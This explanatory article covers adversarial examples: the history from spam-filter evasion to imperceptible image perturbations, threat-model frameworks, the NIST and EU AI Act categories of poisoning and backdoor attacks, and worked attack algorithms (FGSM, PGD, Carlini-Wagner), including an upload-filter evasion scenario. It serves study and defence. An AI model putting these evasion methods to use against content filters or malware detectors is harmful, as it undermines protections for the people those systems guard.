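# Adversarial Examples: Their Threat Models and Defences, and What Poisoning and Backdoor Research Took from Them

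## What is an adversarial example, and where did the research begin?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. For example, a spammer might pad an email with harmless words so that a filter lets it through, or a researcher might alter the pixels of a photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image-recognition program names the wrong object. Adversarial examples are the product of what security researchers call an evasion attack, which changes a trained model's inputs but not the model itself. The field that studies them, adversarial machine learning, also covers poisoning and backdoor attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data from which a model learns. In a backdoor attack, the attacker makes a model behave normally except on inputs that contain a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

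### Classifiers, gradients and measures of change

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which take an input, written as a list of numbers, and return one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "legitimate". For an image, the numbers are the brightness values of the pixels. For an email, each number may be a one or a zero, showing whether a particular vocabulary word occurs. The classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. With only two labels, it can instead compare a single score with a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes.

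During training, a developer feeds the model labelled examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low score. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. Training repeatedly uses this gradient to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls. At test time, the parameters stay fixed and the model labels new inputs. An attacker can then compute the gradient with respect to the input instead, and use it to change the input so that the loss rises.

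To state how far an attacker has moved an input, researchers use a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. Four are common (ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, but everyone treats it as one). They can disagree widely, as two changes to a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels show, with brightness running from 0 to 1:

| Measure | What it computes | One pixel turned from black to white | All 784 pixels shifted by 8/255 |
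|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 1 | 784 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the sizes of the changes | 1 | 24.6 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance (root of the summed squares) | 1 | 0.88 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 1 | 0.031 |

The two changes, a single white pixel and a faint shift of the whole image, are about the same size under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞ the single-pixel change is about 32 times larger than the shift, and under ℓ0 it is 784 times smaller. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how these choices affect attacks on images. Attacks under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ normally change all the pixels slightly, whereas attacks under ℓ1 change a few pixels strongly and leave what looks like salt-and-pepper noise.

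The fraction 8/255 comes from the way computers store images. An ordinary digital image records each brightness value, three per pixel if the image is in colour, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. "At most 8/255 per pixel" is an ℓ∞ limit, which means the attacker may raise or lower every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the full range. Such a limit is called the perturbation budget, usually written ε.

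### A broad definition and a narrow one

Researchers have never agreed on what makes an input an adversarial example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt a broad definition from Ian Goodfellow and others, which covers any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. Such an input need not resemble any other. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition, in which an adversarial example is made by slightly changing an input that the model had handled correctly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens by describing adversarial examples as natural-looking inputs that result from small, well-crafted perturbations of real ones.

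The narrow definition is practical because an experimenter can take a test set with known labels, assume that a small enough change leaves each label correct, and count errors automatically. Under the broad definition, somebody has to judge the right answer for each new input. But the narrow definition excludes spam messages written from scratch and most of what the first researchers in the field studied.

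### Spam filters

When those researchers began, spammers were already getting past statistical filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones, and filter makers kept repairing their products by hand. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled this contest as a game in *Adversarial Classification*. The classifier gains utility from correct labels and loses it through wrong ones. The adversary gains utility from each malicious message that gets through and loses some for each feature it changes, since a message altered too much no longer sells anything.

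Dalvi and colleagues studied a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word (how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail) and compares the total with a threshold. The spammer's best reply is to find the cheapest set of word changes that brings the total below the threshold, and to make them if they cost less than the message is worth. On a corpus of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams, the filter missed 94 of the spams when nobody had tampered with them, and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words. A filter they had built to anticipate this strategy missed 93.

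That recovery assumes the spammer is still targeting the old filter. When the two sides took turns adapting, they never settled into stable strategies. The filter stopped treating words the spammer overused as signs of legitimate email, the spammer dropped them, and in the next round the filter treated them as signs of legitimate email again.

Dalvi and colleagues had also given their spammer complete knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic. The attacker in their paper does not know the filter's weights but can send messages to a test account and see which ones are blocked. The goal is to find a message of minimal adversarial cost, meaning the one closest to the spammer's ideal text that still gets through, without reconstructing the filter. The search starts from a legitimate message and moves it towards the ideal spam. Each step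 removes one difference between the two or replaces two differences with one, and is kept only if the filter still accepts the message. For linear filters with yes-or-no features and an equal cost for every word, Lowd and Meek proved that the resulting message has at most twice the minimal cost.

They then tried it on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With 23,000 dictionary words to choose from, the median attack changed 23 words against naive Bayes and 10 against a maximum-entropy model, another linear classifier. The median number of test messages was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. Using a list of only 1,000 common words reduced these to about 25,000 and 10,000, but the attack had to change a few more words. The medians exclude runs in which the search never found a starting point, which were 16% of runs for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy.

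Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) then took a more general approach in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which classified attacks on learning systems and possible defences. According to Biggio and Roli, the taxonomy included attacks at training time as well as at test time, so attacks on training data were part of the subject from the start. Dalvi and colleagues had excluded such attacks by assuming that their filter learned from data the spammer had not tampered with.

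### The PDF detector that seemed safe

The spam filters in these studies were linear, meaning they gave each feature a weight and added up the results. An attacker who finds the largest weights knows which features to change. By 2010, defenders had begun to spread the weight more evenly so that a spammer would have to alter more words. Meanwhile, more researchers were coming to think that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better.

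Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, seemed to confirm it. They built a malware detector, tested it on about 600,000 PDF files, and then tried to evade it. Biggio and Roli quote their result that the most aggressive evasion strategy Šrndić and Laskov could conceive succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files against a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary. Šrndić and Laskov had no mathematical explanation for this, but guessed that the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert.

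Biggio and Roli answer that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple for anything else, and that nobody needs to invert the transformation, because the gradient of the classifier's score already points to the features that matter. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, turned this into an attack. Šrndić and Laskov were among its authors. Let g(x) be the score, positive for files that the detector considers malicious, and let x⁰ be the attacker's original file. The attacker solves

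minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d is a distance and d_max the budget. The algorithm computes the gradient of g, takes a small step against it, pulls the file back inside the budget if the step went too far, and repeats until the score stops falling.

The detector in their experiment counted keywords in the file. Removing objects from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the attacker could only add keywords, for instance by inserting comments. With 5 to 10 additions, the attack evaded a linear support vector machine almost every time. The RBF version was harder to evade, and neural networks seemed much more robust still. However, this was because the networks' score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective that rewards resemblance to known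 legitimate files, which gives the search a direction where the score is flat. The attack then evaded both the RBF machine and the networks much more often. The attacker could also work without the model itself, because in the version without the added term, a surrogate (a substitute model trained on 100 samples that the target had labelled) served almost as well.

This experiment was smaller, with 1,000 files, and used a different detector, so it did not directly overturn the figure of 0.025%, but it removed the reason for trusting that figure. Biggio and Roli recount that Šrndić and Laskov themselves later used the attack to show that PDF detectors built on nonlinear algorithms were vulnerable. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF-based attacks, credits the gradient attacks with the first demonstration of that weakness.

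### Imperceptible changes to images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple units, represent internally. They had no attacker in mind. Half of the paper is about whether single units carry meaning, and they found that random combinations of units pick out groups of images just as coherent as those picked out by single units. The other half examines the assumption that a network which performs well on new data will give the same label to a correctly classified image and to one very close to it.

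To check it, they looked for the nearest image with a chosen wrong label. For a classifier f, an image x with m brightness values and a wrong label l, they wanted the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m,

where the last condition keeps the result a valid image. The exact problem is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, who refer to a talk by Goodfellow, one of the authors, the team expected to see the background or the structure of the object change. Instead the changes were nearly invisible. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps, and the network labelled the altered images on display "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues gave such inputs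 the name "adversarial examples".

Random noise is far less harmful than designed changes. On handwritten digits, designed changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero, while noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in either. Noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly. The harmful directions must therefore be so rare that random sampling seldom finds them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs might be extremely improbable yet lie close to virtually every image, as rational numbers lie close to every point on a line, but said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

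They also found that examples made for one network could fool another, a tendency later called transferability. The effect was modest when the changes were as small as possible. For two networks of the same design trained on separate halves of the digit data, such examples made for one produced a 5.9% error rate in the other, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar size. Enlarging the changes to 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, while noise of that size still gave only 2.7%.

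In the same experiments, a simple linear classifier also failed, at an average distortion of 0.062. The two small networks fell to zero accuracy at similar distortions, 0.058 and 0.065. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced a quick one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method, pointed out that people had often read the findings as a flaw of deep networks in particular, although linear classifiers have the same problem. The spam work had already given reason to expect this.

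### Minimal change or maximum confidence

Each of the two 2013 papers optimizes the quantity that the other constrains. Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest change that produces a given error, which is a sensible way to measure a network's sensitivity. Biggio and colleagues fix the amount of change and look for the most confident error. They reason that an input that barely crosses the decision boundary is of little use to an attacker, because the defender can catch it by moving the threshold slightly.

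Biggio and Roli go further and call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. For a security assessment, they want a curve that shows how accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. They argue that minimal perturbations indicate only the average level of change, not the worst case. This is right about averages, but the argument is weaker when someone records the minimal distance for every input, because the share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε is the accuracy at budget ε, which gives the whole curve. The stronger reason for preferring confident errors is that an attacker who works from a surrogate model does not know exactly where the target's boundary lies and needs a margin.

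The contrast also doesn't divide security research from deep learning as neatly as the two papers suggest. Both Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek also looked for a minimal change, but they measured it by the spammer's lost sales, whereas Szegedy and colleagues used distance as a stand-in for what a human eye would notice.

### The dispute over the starting date

Biggio and Roli date the field's first seminal work to 2004, with Dalvi and colleagues, and mention even earlier experiments in which fake fingerprints made of plastic-like material misled biometric systems. A workshop on learning in adversarial environments took place in 2007, and in 2011 *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, described an "emerging field of study" under that name. Many later papers imply that the field began in 2014, the year that Biggio and Roli give for Szegedy and colleagues' result.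 Biggio and Roli call this the primary misconception about the subject. They also point to ideas that deep-learning researchers later rediscovered independently, including surrogate models and iterative gradient attacks with a projection step.

Biggio and Roli have a stake in this history because much of the older work is their own, and in one place they overstate what it showed. They say that the 2013 evasion paper showed adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear algorithms, but the digit experiment in that paper attacked a linear support vector machine. The dates do not depend on their account, however, and Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, accept that research on defences against small perturbations developed mostly without close connections to the earlier security work.

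Research on inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model err began about a decade before the work of Szegedy and colleagues. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* still credits them with the first empirical observation of adversarial examples, which is fair if the term covers only changes to images so small that people cannot see them.

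## What does a threat model have to specify?

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and the defender claims security only against attackers who fit that statement. Without one, the claim that a filter is secure means little, because a filter can resist someone who has only a test account and still fail against someone who has read its weights. Dalvi and colleagues assumed a spammer with complete knowledge of the filter, whereas Lowd and Meek assumed one with only a test account. Biggio and Roli set out a version of this three-part scheme that covers poisoning as well as evasion.

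### The attacker's goal

A threat model first has to specify what damage the attacker wants to do. In an integrity violation, the attacker causes particular errors while the system keeps working normally for everyone else, as when a malicious file gets past a detector. In an availability violation, the attacker makes the system useless to its legitimate users, for example by corrupting a spam filter until it blocks ordinary mail. In a privacy violation, the attacker extracts information about the model, its training data or its users.

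A threat model also has to specify which inputs the attacker wants misclassified and which wrong labels count as success. In a sample-specific attack, the attacker wants errors on chosen inputs, such as those of one user, while in an indiscriminate attack, errors on any input will do. In an error-specific attack, the attacker needs a particular wrong label, while in an error-generic attack, any wrong label is enough. If the model has only two labels, each input has only one possible wrong label, so error-specific and error-generic attacks are the same.

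Researchers have used the word "targeted" for both distinctions. Biggio and Roli use it for sample-specific attacks, as does much of the older security literature. Gilmer and colleagues, following earlier work by Papernot and others, use it for attacks that need a specific error, such as a cat labelled as a dog. Biggio and Roli explain in a footnote why they don't adopt this other usage. The same attack can be targeted in one sense and untargeted in the other. Suppose a camera at an office door recognises staff by their faces. An employee who wants the camera to mistake her for anyone else is mounting a sample-specific, error-generic attack, which is called targeted in poisoning papers and untargeted in evasion papers. A vandal who wants the camera to mistake every visitor for the director is mounting an indiscriminate, error-specific attack, which is called untargeted in poisoning papers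 and targeted in evasion papers.

### The attacker's knowledge

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm and the objective it minimises, and w the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm but neither the data nor the parameters. They can collect similar data, perhaps label it by querying the target, and train a surrogate model. An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm either can train a surrogate of some other kind and hope the attack transfers to the target.

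Some papers say that black-box attackers, who can only query the system, have no knowledge of it at all. Biggio and Roli think this is misleading. Anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that it learned from pictures of animals and that its features are pixels. An attacker trying to evade a malware detector has to know at least what kind of features it uses, because inserting code that never runs has no effect on a detector that judges programs by what they do when they run.

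Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, go further and argue that researchers have neglected this part of the threat model, which makes attacks hard to compare. They divide the attacker's knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training process and the defence. Within a category, they rank two pieces of information by whether an attacker who has one could compute the other. For example, an attacker who sees the model's scores can work out the predicted label, which is the one with the highest score, but can't recover the scores from the label alone. Many pairs can't be ranked this way. An attacker who has the training data but can't query the model isn't simply stronger or weaker than one who can query it but has no data, so a single scale from black-box to white-box can't represent both.

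In their survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum confirm that information about the model helps attackers most, but they also find that attackers without it can use information about the training data or training process to mount transfer attacks that are almost as potent. A defender who specifies only a "black-box" attacker may therefore leave out something important, namely what the attacker knows about the training data and process.

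A threat model has to specify how much the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, applies Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which tells designers to assume that the enemy knows how the system works. Just as a cryptographer publishes the algorithm and hides only the key, a defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to the model's output cannot, because an attacker who knows roughly what the output should be can subtract that from the actual output to recover the vector.

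Carlini and colleagues say that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse. This is true of the best possible attack, but not necessarily of the one a tester runs, since a poorly designed white-box attack can fail where a good black-box attack succeeds. They also reject the "zero-knowledge" threat model, in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. Biggio and Roli use the same term for a black-box attacker, so readers again have to check which meaning a paper intends.

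### The attacker's capability

Capability covers what the attacker can modify and in what ways. Biggio and Roli call an attack exploratory if the attacker can manipulate only test data, and causative if the attacker can manipulate training data as well. These correspond to evasion and poisoning, respectively.

The changes that a threat model allows depend on the application. Malware must still work after the attacker alters it, and the attackers of the PDF detector could add keywords but not remove them. For images, a threat model can set a perturbation budget and also a lower and upper limit for each pixel. A researcher can freeze the background by making the two limits equal for each of its pixels. The attacker can then change only the object, which is closer to what someone with a sticker could do. For poisoning, the budget is usually the number of examples that the attacker can inject.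 Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of freedom over test inputs, from changes that no human can detect to inputs of any kind.

A threat model has to limit what the attacker can do. Carlini and colleagues point out that an unconstrained attacker could flip bits in the model's weights or alter an image until it shows something else, and no defence against adversarial examples could be expected to stop that.

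### One formula for evasion and poisoning

Biggio and Roli combine the three parts in a single optimisation problem. Let D_c be the attacker's initial samples, Φ(D_c) the set of manipulated versions that the attacker can produce, and A a function that measures how well a manipulated version D′_c serves the attacker's goal. The best attack is

D*_c ∈ arg max A(D′_c, θ) over all D′_c ∈ Φ(D_c).

The attacker chooses the allowed manipulation that best serves the goal, given what the attacker knows. The goal determines A, θ is the attacker's knowledge, and Φ is the attacker's capability. An attacker with limited knowledge solves the same problem using estimates instead of the true data and parameters.

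In an evasion attack, the attacker can treat inputs one at a time. Let f_l(x′) be the model's score for label l on the altered input x′, and let k be the correct label. For an error-generic attack, the objective is

A(x′, θ) = max over l ≠ k of f_l(x′) − f_k(x′),

that is, the score of the strongest wrong label minus the score of the correct one. Suppose the model gives a picture of a cat the scores 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for car. The objective starts at 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, and the model errs once it rises above zero. The easiest route probably leads to "dog". If the attacker needs "car" in particular, the objective becomes the score for car minus the highest of the others, which starts at −0.6. The attack on the PDF detector fits the same formula, with the negative of the maliciousness score as its objective.

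In a poisoning attack, D′_c is a set of training examples, and A is the trained model's loss on clean data, which the attacker wants to be high. If the attacker wants a specific error instead, they relabel the clean examples with the outputs they want and try to make the loss on those labels low. In both cases, A depends on the poison only through the trained parameters. To evaluate a candidate set exactly, the attacker has to work out what parameters the defender would learn from it. This puts a second optimisation problem inside the first, so poisoning takes far more computation than evasion.

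The common formula shows that the attacker chooses by the same logic in both attacks but intervenes at a different point in each. However, it describes only a single move by the attacker and leaves out whether the defender has already moved or will get to move again.

### The order of play

Gilmer and colleagues treat the order of moves as a separate rule. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender has a large advantage, because a method that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces inputs from a fixed distribution. The defender can collect samples and train a new model to handle them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can fit each input to the finished model, and there is no fixed distribution to learn. Researchers who study small perturbations generally assume that the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues think a series of adversarial example detectors,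 which Carlini and Wagner later broke, was proposed partly because papers had not stated the order of moves.

In practice, attackers and defenders often respond to each other over many rounds. Biggio and Roli describe image spam, which began in 2005 when spammers moved their text into attached pictures to get past text filters. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that reads text in pictures. The spammers then added noise to the pictures, much as websites distort letters to keep out spam bots, and the filter makers trained classifiers on the pictures' visual features instead.

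Biggio and Roli call this kind of defence reactive, because the defender learns from past attacks. A reactive defender sets up honeypots (services deliberately left vulnerable to collect new attacks), retrains often and has experts check the model's decisions. A proactive defender writes down a threat model, simulates the attacks and repairs the system before deploying it. Biggio and Roli favour the proactive approach, since a reactive defender cannot prevent attacks nobody has seen before, but they concede that reaction is sometimes more convenient and effective. That seems right for spam, where one message does little harm and users soon report it, but reaction would be a poor policy for a system in which the first successful attack does most of the damage.

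A threat model should state whether the attacker has seen the current version of the system and how soon the defender can replace it. A filter that its owner retrains every day can be adequate even if an attacker could beat any one version given a month.

### Why a defence without a threat model cannot be tested

Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence itself. They argue that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it, and that a defence proposed without a threat model is often either impossible or trivial to falsify.

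A claim that a classifier is robust has to specify which attackers it covers. If it covers every conceivable attacker, anyone can refute it by painting over the object in the image. If it covers only attackers its authors had in mind but didn't describe, they can dismiss any successful attack as one they hadn't meant to stop. If they instead claim robustness to any change with an ℓ2 size of at most 1.5, a single misclassified image within that limit refutes the claim for that image, and neither side can change the limit afterwards.

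The rule also limits what attackers can claim. Carlini and colleagues say that someone who fools this classifier by changing each pixel by less than 0.1 (an ℓ∞ bound) has learned something useful about it but hasn't broken the defence. On a 28 by 28 grey-scale image, a change of almost 0.1 to every pixel has an ℓ2 norm of nearly 2.8, well outside the defence's stated limit.

They apply the same requirement to researchers with no attacker in mind. Some of these researchers study adversarial examples to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a tester who tries a million random cases has slightly less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, whereas someone who searches for the worst case may find one. The researcher must still specify which cases count, because the worst case is undefined otherwise.

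A falsifiable claim can be precise and true but still useless if the defender specifies too weak an attacker. Carlini and colleagues regard success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum. Gilmer and colleagues add that anyone who studies a set of rules in the name of security should be able to describe at least one real situation in which those rules apply.

### Example: a filter for uploaded images

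In one situation that Gilmer and colleagues describe, a person wants to post compromising images of someone else on social media and has to get them past an automated filter. The images must still clearly show the victim, but they may look edited. A threat model for such a filter might read as follows.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Goal | Integrity violation. The attacker wants the filter to allow one particular prohibited photograph. |
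| Knowledge | White-box. The attacker has a copy of the filter, including its parameters and training data. |
| Capability | The attacker can alter the uploaded file but not the training data. Any crop, recolouring or pixel change is allowed if viewers still recognise the person and what the picture shows. |
| Order of play | The site deploys the filter, and the attacker then studies it before uploading. The site retrains it once a month and repeats the tests. |
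| Claim | For at least 99% of prohibited test photographs, no allowed change gets the photograph through. |

Testing this claim would require human judges, because no norm measures whether viewers still recognise a person. Suppose the site hires them, tries every attack it can devise, and the claim still holds. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner with one photograph then has about a 1% chance of succeeding, if the photograph resembles those in the test.

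A different attacker may want to get any prohibited photograph past the filter, not one particular photograph. Someone advertising a pornographic site, for example, may not care which picture gets through. With a private copy of the filter, this attacker can run the attack on 1,000 pictures, find the ten or so that pass, and upload only those. A 1% failure rate then offers little protection, even though the filter and its test results haven't changed. The filter would be secure against this attacker only if prohibited pictures that can pass were too rare or too hard to find. Gilmer and colleagues note that Barreno and others had made the same distinction between a spammer who needs to deliver a particular message and one who will settle for any.

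### How the taxonomies differ

Biggio and Roli took the core of their scheme from Barreno and others, including the split between causative and exploratory attacks, and extended it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Barreno and others also let the attacker and the defender each assign a penalty to every possible labelling of an input, so that some errors are worse than others. Gilmer and colleagues drop the penalties for simplicity and count each answer as right or wrong. They take the levels of knowledge, including limits on the number of queries, from Papernot and others. Fenaux and Kerschbaum credit an overview by Papernot and others with separating attacks on digital inputs from attacks in the physical world, but complain that it doesn't cover the attacker's information properly.

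The most recent of the large taxonomies is *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It keeps the goals of integrity, availability and privacy and the three levels of knowledge, and counts knowledge of the defence as part of white-box knowledge. It also keeps the older sense of "targeted", in which a targeted poisoning attack is one aimed at a few chosen samples.

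The main change is in capability, where Vassilev and colleagues list six items instead of two. The attacker may control the training data, test data, model parameters or source code, or may have query access. The sixth item, the label limit, means the attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. This longer list distinguishes backdoor attacks, which according to Vassilev and colleagues are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, because the attacker has to plant the trigger and later present it.

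Biggio and Roli had arranged the main attacks in a grid with two empty cells. The NIST taxonomy has entries for both:

| Where the attacker acts | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | Evasion | Empty in the older grid; now energy-latency attacks, which interfere with timely access to the model | Model extraction, recovery of training data |
| Training data | Sample-specific poisoning, backdoors | Poisoning that raises the overall error rate | Empty in the older grid; now backdoor poisoning of generative models |

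For generative models, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth violation, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on the model's use. Their index also lists supply-chain attacks beside the violations, although a supply chain is a route into a system, not an attacker's goal. The categories have grown as researchers discovered new attacks, so an empty cell in such a grid is weak evidence that no attack belongs there.

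### The same categories in European law

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act imposes a legal duty to address several of the same attack classes. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples or model evasion, and confidentiality attacks. The article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err and does not mention small changes, so it follows the broad definition.

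Paragraph 4 deals separately with errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise without an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes, either of which can affect the model, its inputs or its training data.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as remote biometric identification, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I is now 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. The amending regulation did not change the wording of Article 15, but it lets some systems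 meet the cybersecurity requirements by complying with a separate EU regulation. It also allows the Commission to limit the article's application where product law already gives equal protection.

Article 15 names classes of attack but does not supply a threat model. It does not specify the attacker's knowledge, the attacker's budget or the attack success rate that would count as failure, and asks only for solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A general law could hardly set a perturbation budget for every product, so these details have to come from technical standards. The late preparation of those standards was one of the EU's reasons for the postponement. Without them, two providers could test similar products against very different attackers and both claim to comply.

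## How does an attacker find an adversarial example?

An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute how each input value affects the loss and change the input accordingly. An attacker without a copy can attack a similar model instead, or send inputs to the target and learn from its outputs. The search usually takes more work when the attacker sees less, but an attacker who sees only the final label can still find adversarial changes too small for a person to notice.

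### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* derived the simplest white-box attack from a linear model. Suppose the model multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results, and returns one label if the total w·x is positive and the other if it is negative. A change η moves the score by w·η. If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the score falls furthest when every value moves by the full ε against the sign of its weight:

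η = −ε sign(w).

With n weights of mean size m, the score moves by ε·m·n. For 1,000 weights of mean size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. An input with a score of 0.6 ends at −0.4 and gets the other label, although no value has changed by more than 0.01. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.03 if every weight has a size of exactly 0.1. The designed change moves the score further as inputs get longer, provided the weights don't shrink to match, while its ℓ∞ size stays the same.

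A neural network isn't linear, but close to a given input its loss J is roughly a straight-line function of the input values, and the gradient plays the part of the weights. The attacker adds

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the parameters and y for the correct label. The sign is now positive because the attacker wants the loss to rise. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker uses the loss for that label and subtracts the change instead. Either way, the attack needs only one gradient computation.

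For a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, the method finds the worst possible change exactly, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. At the same budget, a small network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The straight-line approximation becomes less accurate further from the original image. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in which the error rate stayed between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps. A budget sixteen times larger should allow a much more successful attack, so taking one large step probably wastes most of it.

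### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Biggio and colleagues had already done this with their PDF files. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a version with random starts the standard attack on image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Pick a random point within the budget around the original image.
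2. Compute the gradient of the loss there and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the allowed set. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest allowed value, and do the same for any pixel outside the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points, and count the attack as a success if any run produces an error.

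In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where L is the loss and Π is the projection. Suppose a pixel started at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and α is 0.01. If the pixel has reached 0.525 and the gradient pushes it up again, the step takes it to 0.535 and the projection returns it to 0.53.

Mądry and colleagues tried the attack on a digit classifier they had trained to resist it, with a budget of 0.3. The classifier got 98.8% of unaltered digits right and 95.6% of those altered by the fast gradient sign method. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% against a single run of 40 steps and to 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps each. The 20 runs took 2,000 gradient computations per image instead of one, but testing with only the fast gradient sign method would have missed about two-thirds of the errors they caused.

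They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, but the loss at those points was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better. They acknowledged that there might be isolated points with a much higher loss that such a search would not find.

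### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Projected gradient descent looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the question that Szegedy and colleagues had asked, namely how small a change δ can produce a chosen wrong label t. In the ℓ2 version, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where f falls to zero or below once the model returns t, and c sets the importance of the error relative to the size of the change.

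The choice of f matters a great deal. Most classifiers first compute a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then apply a function called softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the logits for a picture are 20 for cat, 0 for dog and 0 for car. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.999999996. If the attacker raises the logit for car to 1, the probability of "cat" falls by a few billionths, so an attack that follows the probability has almost nothing to go on. The gap between the two logits, however, has shrunk from 20 to 19. Carlini and Wagner therefore use the logits Z:

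f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

With κ at zero, the term stops rewarding further change once t's score matches the highest score among the other classes. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t's score exceeds that score by κ.

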